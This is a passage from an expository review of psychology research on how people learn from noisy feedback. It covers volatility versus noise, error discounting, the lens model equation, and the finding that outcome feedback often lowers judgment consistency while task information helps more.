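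Pulcu and Browning argue that these experiments made it too easy to distinguish noise from change. Diederen and Schultz indicated the level of noise with a bar, and the jumps in Nassar's task were much larger than the noise. Neither experiment shows that people can tell noise from change when both produce outcomes of similar size and nobody tells them which is which.

### People who mistake noise for change

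Pulcu and Browning designed such a task. Seventy people chose between two shapes in six blocks of 60 trials, and each choice led to both a win and a loss. The experimenters varied the volatility and the noise of the wins and losses independently. Blocks with high volatility and low noise had about the same range of outcomes as blocks with low volatility and high noise, so only the order of the outcomes distinguished them.

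Participants had higher learning rates when volatility was higher, but they did not consistently lower them when noise was higher. In blocks with low volatility, more noise raised their learning rates instead, which is what mistaking noise for change should produce. In blocks with high volatility, more noise lowered them slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

To find what could cause this pattern, Pulcu and Browning altered a statistical model that normally responded correctly to both noise and volatility. When they removed its ability to follow changes in noise, it raised its learning rate in noisy blocks far more consistently than people did. The model behaved more like people under a milder alteration, which made its estimates of noise and volatility coarser until, in the extreme case, it could represent each only as high or low. The coarser model still learned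 faster when volatility rose but no longer responded reliably to noise. People may therefore be able to estimate noise, but too imprecisely to distinguish it from volatility.

Results were more favorable in a much larger experiment. In Fang and Piray (2026), *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, 2,532 people used a bucket to try to catch bags of coins that a hidden bird dropped. The bird moved, which made the task volatile, and wind blew the bags off course, which made it noisy. Each person played four blocks, one for each combination of high or low volatility and high or low noise. Fang and Piray measured the learning rate directly, by dividing the distance people moved the bucket after each miss by the size of the miss.

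On average, participants learned faster when volatility was high and more slowly when noise was high. This replicates the result of an earlier experiment by Piray and Daw with the same task. The effect of noise was, if anything, more consistent than the effect of volatility.

The average concealed large differences between people. Fang and Piray sorted participants using cutoffs from a separate sample of 643 people.

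| Group | Response to more volatility | Response to more noise | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | learned faster | learned more slowly | 526 |
| Stochasticity-blind | learned faster | learned faster | 349 |
| Volatility-blind | learned more slowly | learned more slowly | 315 |
| Not classified | | | 1,342 |

About one person in seven responded correctly to volatility but learned faster when noise rose. This fits the idea that they mistook noise for change. But each person's response was estimated from four blocks, so chance may have put some people in the wrong group. Fang and Piray leave it to later work to test whether people stay in the same group over time.

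One plausible reason people handled noise better in the bird task than in the shapes task is that they knew from the story that the bird moved and the wind blew, though not how much. People choosing between shapes had to discover that there were two sources of variation. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, where a person moved the bucket showed their estimate on every trial, while a choice between two shapes showed only which one seemed better.

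Some people may overreact to noise because they expect change from the start. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* (2018) summarizes earlier modeling work in which people tended to assume that their environment could change abruptly, even when it was stable. The same assumption could make a player in the guessing game give too much weight to the last light.

Piray and Daw proposed that anxious people are especially likely to mistake noise for change. Fang and Piray's evidence for this is mixed. The stochasticity-blind group scored higher than the volatility-blind group on a combined measure of anxiety and depression, but across the whole sample, scores on that measure were not significantly related to how people responded to noise. People with higher scores had higher learning rates overall. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*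 (2025) is also inconclusive. In its first experiment, more anxious people were more likely to switch after a loss when noise was high and volatility low, but the corresponding rise in their learning rate was not significant.

### Learning to ignore errors

Some people do the opposite of chasing noise and gradually stop reacting to errors. Psychologists call this error discounting or feedback discounting. In 1999 Kruschke and Johansen proposed that learners do this when they notice that some errors are unavoidable. Their model multiplies the learning rate on trial *n* by

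1 / (1 + *ρn*)

where *ρ* sets how quickly the person discounts errors. With *ρ* = 0.01, the learning rate falls to half its initial value after 100 trials and to an eighth after 700. This resembles the shrinking rate of an ordinary average, and it suits a task whose odds never change.

*Feedback Discounting in Probabilistic Categorization* (Sewell, Warren and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence for error discounting, including a 2011 experiment in which Craig, Lewandowsky and Little had people sort simple stimuli into two categories. Each stimulus belonged to a given category only some of the time, and the odds reversed after a varying number of trials. Every learning model they tried fitted people's choices better with error discounting than without it.

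Sewell and colleagues ran a similar task without a reversal. Participants saw a circle with a line at one of four angles and guessed whether it belonged to category A or B. Depending on the angle, the answer was A 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The best policy was to choose the more likely category for the angle shown on all 720 trials. The discounting model fitted the choices of 11 of the 29 people in the analysis significantly better. Those 11 came close to the best policy, while the other 18 chose each category roughly as often as it was correct for that angle.

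This division was based only on people's choices, so recordings of brain activity provide independent evidence that the discounters processed feedback less. Electrodes on the scalp usually pick up a dip in voltage a few tenths of a second after feedback, and the dip is larger after errors. In the 11 discounters it had practically disappeared, while in the others it shrank only gradually as they learned. It is less clear that discounting caused the discounters' better choices, because, according to the fitted model, they were also more consistent in picking the category they favored.

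Discounting errors can leave a learner with a very low learning rate, which makes it slow to notice when the task changes. Sewell and colleagues describe experiments by Edgell and Morrissey (1987) in which no cue was useful at first, and then a particular combination of cues became informative. People underused that combination, as they would if they had stopped paying attention to their errors.

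How much people discount feedback also seems to depend on their beliefs about the task. In a 2017 experiment by Schiffer and colleagues, participants learned in advance that the rules were either likely or unlikely to reverse. Before any reversal, the two conditions were identical, but the brain responded less to feedback when participants expected the rules to stay the same.

Confidence has a similar effect. In *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues (2025) had people learn which mouse button went with each of two pictures. After each response, participants saw a happy or an unhappy face, which they knew was misleading 25% of the time. The correct button was fixed, so the noise came from errors in the feedback rather than irreducible uncertainty.

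Even a perfect reasoner reacts less to an unhappy face as she grows more confident in her answer. One unhappy face should lower her confidence from 75% to 50%, but only from 95% to 86%. As expected, more confident participants changed their beliefs less after feedback, and their brains responded to it less strongly.

In a third experiment, participants could pay for feedback, and confident people were less willing to. Their decisions depended on how sure they felt rather than on how accurate they were. Someone who becomes confident too early may therefore stop looking at the outcomes that would have corrected her.

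## Learning to predict from several imperfect cues

A person who guesses lights or estimates a travel time has only one quantity to learn about, but many practical judgments combine several cues. A college might predict a student's exam mark from past grades, coursework and absences, none of which fully determines the mark. Psychologists studying this kind of judgment found that people who saw the outcomes sometimes predicted worse than people who did not.

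On each trial of a typical experiment, the participant sees the values of two or more cues and predicts a number. With outcome feedback, the correct number then appears. The experimenter has usually generated it from a fixed rule:

outcome = (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + … + random error

The weights stay the same. The random error changes on every trial and is unrelated to the cues, so it is irreducible uncertainty. The best policy is to learn the weights and then apply them consistently to every case, no matter how far off the last prediction was.

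Researchers call this multiple-cue probability learning. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on it and on the simpler one-cue version.

### The lens model equation

A person can predict badly because she has the wrong rule, applies the right rule inconsistently, or faces an outcome that is hard to predict. The lens model equation separates these causes. It builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who treated the outcome and the judgment as two separate functions of the same cues. Rose (1974), in *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*, sets out Tucker's 1964 derivation, which starts by rescaling outcomes and judgments so that each has a variance of 1.

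1. Regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the outcome. The correlation between this sum and the outcome is the predictability of the task, *Re*. The sum accounts for a share *Re*² of the variance in outcomes, and the remainder has variance 1 − *Re*².
2. A second regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the person's judgments. Here the correlation is response consistency, *Rs*. The remainder, with variance 1 − *Rs*², is the part of her judgments that does not follow her own rule.
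3. Achievement is the correlation between judgments and outcomes. Regression leaves each remainder uncorrelated with the cues, so achievement has only two sources: a relationship between the two weighted sums, and a relationship between the two remainders.
4. Each relationship equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The correlation between the weighted sums is called matching, *G*, and the correlation between the remainders is called *C*.

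The result is

achievement = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

If the remainder of the outcome is pure chance, nobody can anticipate it, and *C* is zero apart from sampling error. *C* can differ from zero if the person has information that the regression leaves out, or if she correctly uses a cue whose effect does not follow a straight line. In most laboratory tasks neither applies, and the equation reduces to

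achievement = matching × predictability × response consistency

Matching measures whether the person has the right rule, and consistency measures how closely she follows it. With matching of 0.95 and predictability of 0.70, achievement is 0.63 if consistency is 0.95 but only 0.47 if it is 0.70. A person can therefore know the rule almost perfectly and still predict badly because she applies it inconsistently.

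A low *Rs* could also mean that someone is consistently following a more complicated rule than a weighted sum. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, checked this in 1978 by comparing *Rs* with how closely people's repeated judgments of the same case matched. According to Holzworth, the two measures agreed closely, so most of the inconsistency was real.

In an early experiment that illustrates the equation, Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues and outcome feedback. The best possible achievement was 0.83, and people reached about 0.73. The correct weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and people's judgments reflected weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Their consistency was about 0.90, and their judgments correlated at about 0.85 with those of the best rule. That correlation equals matching times consistency, so matching was about 0.94. People can evidently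 learn a good deal from noisy outcomes when there are few cues and each has a simple effect.

### Experiments in which outcomes did not help

Todd and Hammond (1965) compared outcome feedback with what they called lens model feedback, which let people compare how much they relied on each cue with how much it actually counted. Seventy-two students at the University of Colorado looked at cards showing a circle and estimated a number printed on the back. The cues were the size of the circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group received outcome feedback, another received lens model feedback, and a third received both. Lens model feedback worked better than outcome feedback, and students who received both did no better than those who received lens model feedback alone.

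This experiment showed that outcomes added nothing. Hammond, Summers and Deane reported a stronger result in their 1973 article "Negative effects of outcome-feedback in multiple-cue probability learning". They gave thirty undergraduates outcome feedback, information about the properties of the task, or both. According to Holzworth's summary, outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and impeded performance.

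The claim that seeing outcomes did harm is based on comparing two of these groups, one that received only task information and one that also saw outcomes. Both groups were small, since the experiment divided 30 people into three groups. The experimenters had also already told both groups about the task, so people had little left to learn from outcomes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that outcomes can disrupt the use of a known rule than that they prevent people from discovering one.

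Later experiments found that outcome feedback hurt performance by making people's responses less consistent. Holzworth and Doherty (1976) first found no difference between outcome feedback alone and outcome feedback combined with three kinds of additional information. They then gave two groups the additional information without the outcomes. Consistency rose sharply in these groups, and achievement rose with it.

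Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) tested 160 students with and without outcome feedback, crossed with two other kinds of information, so some students received no feedback at all. Outcome feedback significantly lowered consistency. In a 1977 experiment with another 160 students, Schmitt, Coyle and Saari again found lower consistency with outcome feedback, but also slightly better matching. Holzworth's summary of that experiment suggests that outcomes taught people a little about the rule but made them apply it less consistently.

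### How random errors lower consistency

Suppose a participant has learned the right weights, but on one trial a large random error puts the outcome far above her prediction. If she takes this as evidence against her rule, she might raise all her predictions, or give more weight to whichever cue happened to be high. She then judges the next case by a slightly different rule, and the next outcome prompts another change. Her rule may still be right on average, so matching stays high. But her consistency falls, because she no longer gives the same answer to identical cases.

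The formula for a constant learning rate gives an idea of how much accuracy she loses. If she knew the weights exactly but shifted the general level of her predictions by half of her latest error after every trial, that level would vary around the correct one with a variance equal to one third of the noise variance.

| Predictability | Response consistency | Achievement | Best possible achievement |
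|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The same habit is almost harmless when outcomes are predictable, but it reduces achievement by 29% when predictability is 0.50. If people react to noise in this way, they should be less consistent in noisier tasks. Brehmer found this pattern in several experiments, including one with 128 undergraduates in 1974, and concluded that inconsistency was why people's policies fell short of the best one.

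Experiments that directly changed the noise in the feedback provide stronger evidence. In 1973, Connolly and Miklausich added three different amounts of error to the answers that participants saw. This is more like a faulty checker than irreducible uncertainty, because the answers shown differed from the true ones. Participants performed worse when the errors were larger, mainly because larger errors reduced their "cognitive control", or response consistency.

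In a 1977 dissertation, Howson gave every participant complete instructions for the task, then varied the feedback. Some participants received none, some received noisy outcomes ("probabilistic feedback"), and some received "calculated feedback", presumably the rule's answer before any random error was added. Participants who saw noisy outcomes did worse than those who received no feedback, and those who saw calculated answers did best. Performance improved when the noisy outcomes stopped. It fell when they began for people who had previously received no feedback, though those people believed they were becoming more accurate. Holzworth's account gives no sample size, but the comparison is unusually direct because the participants knew the rule and only the feedback differed.

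People also abandon good rules in tasks where they choose between options. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) describes a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which participants received a rule that would have given the right answer 70% of the time. Participants with an incentive to do well were more willing to abandon the rule and performed worse than those without an incentive. When a rule fails on 30% of trials, a motivated person has many occasions to look for a better one, even if none exists.

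### Brehmer's case against experience

In the 1980 article "In one word: Not from experience", Brehmer argued that, contrary to common belief, nobody had shown that experience improves people's judgments. Brehmer blamed several biases: people look for evidence that confirms their ideas, disregard evidence against them, and make mistaken assumptions about causes. Brehmer also drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that observations test ideas people already have but do not supply those ideas. A person who considers only rules that work every time will therefore not arrive at a probabilistic rule, however many outcomes she sees.

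A mistaken belief in exact rules does not seem to be the whole problem, because telling people about the randomness did not solve it. In 1978, Brehmer and Kuylenstierna ran four experiments with a total of 132 students, using tasks with a single cue. Telling students that the task was probabilistic did not lead them to adopt statistical strategies, and instructing them to use such strategies did not improve their performance. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers with 32 undergraduates, participants who were told how large an error to expect even with the best strategy did worse than those who were not told.

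Brehmer and Kuylenstierna concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out a statistical strategy, which requires combining many remembered cases. Holzworth describes a 1977 experiment by Lindberg and Brehmer that partly supports this. Some of its 32 participants received the whole distribution of outcomes for each combination of cue values, which reduced the burden on memory, and some could choose which cases to see. Both kinds of help led participants to form better rules and apply them more consistently. But even participants who had both kinds of help and used the best rules did not apply them with full consistency.

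Todd and Hammond had proposed a different explanation in 1965, that an outcome shows a prediction was wrong but not how to correct it. If a student's exam mark is lower than predicted, grades may deserve less weight, absences may deserve more, or the rule may need no change. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, argue that later evidence favors this explanation over Brehmer's. They cite experiments in which each cue was an adviser's estimate of the outcome. The outcome then showed which adviser had come closer, and people learned faster from outcomes than they do in the usual task.

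People can learn from experience which cues matter, even if they do not learn to ignore the noise. In the 1965 experiment by Peterson and colleagues, 57 people learned approximately correct weights from outcomes alone, and they had the weights in the right order within the first 40 trials. Brehmer's title is therefore also too sweeping for the laboratory evidence.

### Varying how predictable the task is

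*The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* (Adelman, 1981) found that outcome feedback can be less effective than cognitive feedback even when the cues determine the outcome exactly. When the names of the cues gave no hint about how they worked, people who received cognitive feedback achieved more than those who received outcome feedback, so noise cannot be the only reason outcome feedback does badly. Todd and Hammond's explanation would predict this result, because working out several weights from one number at a time is difficult even without random error.

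In a dissertation on the same question, which Holzworth summarizes, Adelman found that when the names of the cues suggested the correct relationships, people with outcome feedback did as well as people with cognitive feedback. Prior knowledge had already given them a good idea of the rule, so they did not have to infer it from the outcomes.

Goldsberry (1984), in *The Effects of Feedback and Predictability of Human Judgment*, compared outcome feedback with "response feedback" at three levels of task predictability. In its simplest form, response feedback gave only the direction of a participant's error. Outcome feedback was worse at every level, and the gap grew as predictability rose. Goldsberry had expected the gap to close, and one would expect it to shrink if noise were its main cause.

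A control group in the same experiment received no feedback. When Goldsberry gave every group equal access to information about the task, the control group did as well as the others or better. Performance with outcome feedback got worse when Goldsberry removed the need to remember past outcomes. This is some evidence against the view that people fail mainly because they cannot remember enough cases.

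Outcome feedback did better in a laboratory experiment on accounting judgments. In *Effects of Feedback and Task Predictability on Task Learning and Judgment Accuracy*, Hirst, Luckett and Trotman (1999) found that it improved accuracy at both high and medium predictability. People learned more about the task and did not become less consistent, even when the outcomes were partly random. Hirst and colleagues suggest that the harm psychologists found may be limited in accounting, where the people making judgments have experience with the task. Someone who already has good reasons for a rule may be slower to abandon it after one bad result, though the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

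It is also uncertain how strongly noise reduces consistency across tasks in general. In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, the correlation between predictability and consistency across 259 task environments was only 0.08. That comparison mixes tasks that differ in many other ways, so it does not refute Brehmer's experiments, which varied predictability while holding the task's other features constant. But it suggests that noise is one of many influences on consistency.

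The most plausible reading is that outcome feedback has two separate weaknesses. A single outcome gives little information about which of several weights to change, even in a perfectly predictable task. Random error also gives people reasons to change a rule that was already right. Adelman's experiment isolates the first weakness, and Howson's isolates the second, since its participants already knew the rule.

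### Less bias but more scatter

Niu and Harvey measured a benefit and a drawback of outcome feedback in the same forecasts. In their first experiment, people saw a country's inflation figures for each year from 2009 to 2018 and forecast the figure for 2019. They did this for 20 real countries whose names were hidden. One group learned the actual figure after each of the first ten forecasts but not after the last ten. The other group never received feedback. The analysis covered 87 people.

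People tend to overestimate future inflation. Feedback reduced this bias by about two fifths but also made the forecasts more scattered. The figures below are averages over all 20 forecasts, in percentage points.

| Measure | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (forecast minus actual) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Scatter around each person's own trend in errors | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Size of error, ignoring direction | 0.88 | 0.88 |

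The gain and the loss canceled out. The measure of scatter also includes the unpredictability of inflation, which was the same for both groups because they forecast the same countries. The scatter in the judgments alone must therefore have differed by a larger proportion than the difference between 0.78 and 0.68.

Niu and Harvey suggest that the outcomes made inflation look more volatile than people had assumed, so they tried to imitate this volatility in their forecasts. In the last ten forecasts, after the outcomes had stopped, scatter was still 0.75 in the feedback group, compared with 0.66 in the other. This fits their explanation better than the alternative that people adjusted their approach after each error, as in the tasks with several cues. If people had done that, scatter should have fallen once the outcomes stopped, just as Howson's participants improved when their noisy feedback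 ended.

A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, gave some people feedback after every forecast, some after every second one and some after every fifth. Bias fell by a similar amount in all three groups. This makes sense for a bias that affects nearly every forecast, because a few outcomes are enough to reveal it.

The experiment also varied the form of the feedback. Some people saw single outcomes, while others saw averages over their recent forecasts and were told how far they had over- or underestimated. Single outcomes after every forecast again produced more scatter than no feedback (0.76 against 0.71), but the averages did not. Less frequent or averaged feedback might keep the benefit without the added scatter, but the experiment did not show that either one reduced people's overall error.

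### How severely errors are scored

Feedback is often a score, such as a grade or a profit, rather than the correct answer. A low score can result from a poor decision or from harsh scoring, and a learner who knows neither the task nor the scoring can't easily tell which. Hogarth and colleagues studied this problem by varying exactingness, their term for how severely errors are penalized.

In their first experiment, 121 people saw the value of one cue and chose a number between 1 and 1,000. They knew that they should earn as many points as possible, but not how the game calculated them:

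points = 500 − *a* × (chosen number − correct number)²

The constant *a* was 0.01 in the lenient condition, 0.05 in the intermediate one and 0.50 in the exacting one. An error of 50 earned 475 points under lenient scoring and lost 750 under exacting scoring. Participants also saw two numbers besides their score, which could help them if they worked out what the numbers meant. Everyone played two rounds of 30 trials. The table gives results for the second round. Inconsistency is the standard deviation of each person's choices around their own fitted rule.

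| Scoring | Points for an error of 50 | Average error | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 475 | 150 | 107 |
| Intermediate | 375 | 106 | 96 |
| Exacting | −750 | 161 | 144 |

People learned best under intermediate scoring. Hogarth and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. When scoring is lenient, good and bad choices earn similar points, so the score provides little guidance. When scoring is exacting, most scores are negative, and people keep switching strategies in search of something better. Only 5% of participants in the exacting condition averaged above zero in the second round, compared with 68% in the lenient condition.

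The task contained very little noise. The cue and the correct number had a correlation of 0.99, so the random part of the correct number had a standard deviation of only about 20. A player with the perfect rule would still lose about 200 points per trial to chance under exacting scoring, compared with about 4 under lenient scoring. Roughly one trial in nine would give a negative score under exacting scoring, so chance can look like failure even when the player's rule is perfect.

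The effect of financial incentives on error depended significantly on how severe the scoring was. Half the participants could earn up to $5 per round, depending on their average score. Over both rounds, their average error under lenient scoring was 141, compared with 211 for participants without incentives. Under exacting scoring, it was 199 with incentives and 181 without, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. Incentives seem to have made people more careful when their scores were encouraging and more restless when they were not.

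In the last of their five experiments, Hogarth and colleagues changed the conditions to make harsh scores less discouraging. Performance then improved steadily as scoring became stricter, which suggests that large penalties can be informative as long as people do not respond by abandoning their strategy.

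## What information about the task adds, and where it fails

Outcome feedback does little to help people find the right weights, and it repeatedly gives them reasons to abandon those weights. Task information should solve both problems because it gives people the weights and shows how large the random errors are. Most experiments support this, but the benefit depends on whether people can use the information and accept that even the right rule will often predict incorrectly.

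### Which part of cognitive feedback helps

Early experiments often gave people several kinds of cognitive feedback at once. Todd and Hammond's lens model feedback, for example, described both the task and the student's own policy. Students who improved with such feedback may have done so by learning about the task, learning about their own policy, or comparing the two.

In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the experiments to find out which part of cognitive feedback mattered. According to Holzworth, they concluded that cognitive feedback improves judgment, and that the improvement comes from information about the task rather than about one's own policy. A 1965 experiment by Newton shows this pattern. Five groups of people received different mixtures of feedback while predicting students' grade averages from four cues. Accuracy improved significantly in the three groups whose feedback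 included how strongly each cue was related to the grades.

Balzer and colleagues then tested the components directly by having 133 undergraduates predict how many games major league baseball teams had won. A week later, the students received one of four kinds of feedback or none, and made the predictions again.

| Feedback | Better than no feedback? |
|---|---|
| Task information | Yes |
| Information about one's own policy | No |
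| Both of these | Yes |
| Both, plus how well one's judgments fit the task | Yes |

The groups that received additional components did no better than the group that received task information alone. Students rated all the kinds of feedback about equally understandable and helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to what had helped them.

With only about 27 students per group, this experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the other components. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) replicated it with 323 students, about 80 for each of the four kinds of feedback, in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*. Again, performance improved only with task information. It made little difference whether the feedback came as numbers or graphs, or was brief or more detailed. Neither experiment had a group that learned only how well their judgments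 fit the task, so the results show only what that component adds to the others.

Information about one's own policy doesn't help by itself. Someone who learns that she gives past grades a weight of 0.4 still cannot tell whether that is too much or too little.

Feedback often fails to help, or does harm, outside these tasks too. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 results from many kinds of work. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention from the task to the self. That would fit the advantage of task information, but the baseball experiments do not test it.

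### Knowing how large a miss to expect

Suppose that exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 and that the predictability of the task is 0.80. The cues then leave a share of 1 − 0.80², or 0.36, of the variance unexplained. The standard deviation of the random error is therefore

15 × √0.36 = 9 marks

If the errors are normally distributed, someone with exactly the right weights will still miss by 9 marks or more on about one student in three. Someone who knows this has no reason to change their rule after a miss of that size. A miss of 30 marks, which should happen about once in 1,000 students, would be a good reason to check the rule.

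Task information also replaces a large amount of experience. If the cues are unrelated to one another and every variable has a standard deviation of 1, a weight estimated from *n* cases has a standard error of about

√((1 − *Re*²) / *n*)

where *Re* is the predictability of the task. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, a statistician would need about 39 cases if predictability is 0.95, 144 if it is 0.80, and 300 if it is 0.50. People who can't remember every case would need more. A list of the correct weights gives them the same knowledge immediately, and the noisier the task, the more cases it saves them.

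A 1988 experiment by Sniezek supports the idea that summaries help because they remove the chance variation in single cases. As Holzworth describes it, 84 undergraduates made predictions, which became more consistent and more accurate with information about the average of past outcomes and the range that contained the middle half of them. Seeing the exact outcome of one randomly chosen past case led the students to better weights but made their predictions less consistent and less accurate. Although the summaries helped, the students made too little use of them.

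Knowing the rule and its limits does not always stop people from reacting to noise. In their 1986 experiments, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen let participants use a rule that was right 70% of the time, and varied the instructions. They told some participants that 70% was about as well as anyone could do, encouraged others to beat the rule, and warned a third group that abandoning it would probably lead to poor results. Participants who were told about the 70% limit did as badly as those encouraged to beat the rule, while those who were warned did best. The warning made people more consistent, whereas the other participants changed strategy more often after a wrong judgment.

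Kuylenstierna and Brehmer found something similar in 1981, when they gave 32 high school students memory aids and instructions about the statistical nature of the task. Both helped somewhat, but the students kept trying complicated rules to account for the random errors. Telling people about the randomness in a task gives them a good reason to ignore ordinary prediction errors, but many need to be persuaded to do so.

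### Gains across many experiments

Karelaia and Hogarth compared feedback across a much larger set of experiments. They measured performance as matching multiplied by response consistency, which leaves out the task's predictability, and calculated how much it rose between the first and last blocks of trials. The last column below is the sum of the two before it.

| Feedback | Environments | Performance at the start | Average gain | Performance at the end |
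|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Information about one's own policy | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

An environment here is one task as one set of participants experienced it, and some environments combined several kinds of feedback.

People who received task information gained the most, but they started lowest and finished no higher than the others. Someone who starts at 0.35 has more room to improve than someone who starts at 0.49, so the raw gains cannot show that task information caused the larger improvement. The row for no feedback is also based on only ten environments, where people may have improved just by settling on one way of using the cues.

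Karelaia and Hogarth used regression to control for starting levels and for features of the task, such as the number of cues. Across the three versions they fitted to 91 environments, a starting level 0.10 lower was associated with an additional gain of 0.03 to 0.06. Starting levels differed by 0.14 between task information and no feedback, which alone would produce a difference in gains of 0.04 to 0.08. The actual difference was 0.07, so starting levels could account for most or all of it.

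After these adjustments, task information still added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain in performance. It was the only kind of feedback with a significant effect in all three versions, and neither outcome feedback nor information about one's own policy had a significant effect in any of them. But when Karelaia and Hogarth analyzed gains in achievement (the correlation between judgments and outcomes), task information had no significant effect either.

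The meta-analysis is therefore weaker evidence for task information than its summary suggests. Researchers chose which tasks to combine with which feedback, and Karelaia and Hogarth treat their significance tests as rough guides because the environments are not a random sample. The baseball experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned people to feedback at random, while the meta-analysis mainly adds a wider range of tasks.

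These figures come from the 2007 working paper, which covers 259 environments from 78 papers. The version published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so Karelaia and Hogarth must have both added and removed material. They reached the same conclusion about task information in both versions.

The near-zero correlation they found between predictability and consistency counts against the view that noise is what spoils people's judgment. Matching was also nearly uncorrelated with predictability (−0.01). In the 45 environments from field studies, however, people were clearly more consistent when outcomes were more predictable (a correlation of 0.52).

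Measurement error may hide part of the relationship. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found that correcting for it raised the estimates of the lens model's components and reduced the differences between studies. It is also possible that task information helps mainly by supplying the rule, which people need however much noise there is. This would explain why Adelman found an advantage for cognitive feedback even when the cues determined the outcome exactly.

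### Weights that do not show a direction

The largest experiment on additional feedback found no benefit. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, had 972 students at Indiana University predict whether a left or a right arrow would appear next. The two cues were a figure's shape, which was either a square or a triangle, and the bars that made up the figure, which were either vertical or horizontal. In one task only one cue was informative, and in the other both were.

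Every student saw the correct arrow after each of 300 trials. Most also received a message every 10 or 20 trials, which showed the correct cue weights, the student's own weights, both, or the percentage of correct predictions. Some students received messages covering only the last 10 or 20 trials, some received messages covering all trials so far, and some received both kinds. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last 100 trials, with the range across these three arrangements.

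| Message | One informative cue | Two informative cues |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcomes only) | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Correct weights | 73.4–75.1 | 67.4–70.1 |
| Student's own weights | 72.8–75.6 | 69.9–71.0 |
| Both sets of weights | 70.4–75.0 | 65.6–70.5 |
| Percentage correct | 71.3–76.9 | 69.7–72.2 |

A student who always followed the more informative cue would have been right about 82% of the time in the task with one informative cue and 80% in the other. Students therefore had room to improve, but the messages did not improve their performance.

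The detailed results in Castellan's paper are less negative than its abstract, which states that every kind of message except the percentage correct made performance worse. The kind of message made no systematic difference to how often students were right. It did affect how close they came to always choosing the more likely arrow, but this effect had largely disappeared by the last 100 trials, and its direction depended on the task. Students who saw their percentage correct came closer to the best policy than those who saw weights when both cues were informative, but were further from it when only one was. Overall, the messages did not help, and any harm was small and mostly temporary.

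The messages may have failed to help partly because weights calculated from the last 20 trials are noisy. In a sample of that size, the correlation for a useless cue has a standard error of about 0.23, so a student could easily see a sizable weight for a cue that predicted nothing. Castellan suggests that this variability may be the main reason short-term messages did badly. Task information loses much of its advantage over outcomes when it is calculated from so few outcomes.

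The messages also did not show which value of a cue predicted which arrow. If past grades have a positive weight in predicting exam marks, higher grades clearly predict higher marks. But a student given a weight of 0.6 for shape still has to learn from outcomes whether a square predicts the left arrow or the right one.

Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, investigated why additional feedback usually helps with numerical cues but not with two-valued ones. Their three experiments showed that it can help with two-valued cues if it lets people work out which direction each cue points. Participants then seem to have simply added up the evidence from the cues, which improved their predictions even though the true relationship was more complicated.

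People have trouble learning how a cue is related to an outcome when the direction is the opposite of what they expect. Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, gave 80 students tasks with two cues, and the students failed to learn the tasks in which higher cue values meant lower outcomes. Information about direction helps only people who can keep it in mind and apply it. Holzworth describes a 1997 experiment by Chasseigne, Mullet and Stewart in which one of three cues was inversely related to the outcome. An explicit description of how each cue was related to the outcome improved predictions among people aged 20 to 30 and 65 to 75, but not among those aged 76 to 90.

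### Information in a form people can use

The format of task information matters more when a cue has a curved effect. Castellan describes an experiment that Hammond reported in 1971, in which people did not benefit from learning the correlation between a cue and an outcome when the relationship was curved, but did better with a graph or a verbal description. If the best outcomes occur at medium values of a cue, the correlation can be close to zero, which would make a useful cue look useless.

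Some people cannot use statistical descriptions. In 1981, Hendrix and Dudycha gave 150 people different amounts of information about the cues before a task of 200 trials. According to Holzworth's summary, people without statistical training could not use the information to improve their performance. But they did very well without any information or feedback when the cues had meaningful names, presumably because the names suggested how the cues worked.

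Giving people exact numbers does not guarantee that they will end up with a better rule, and the detail can also hinder them. In Zellinger's 1982 dissertation, 48 groups of three people made joint predictions. The groups received outcomes, a ranking of the cues, the exact strength of each cue, or no feedback. Those with no feedback or less detailed feedback tended to do better on matching and consistency than those with detailed feedback, although their achievement did not differ.

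### Diagnosing patients and managing projects

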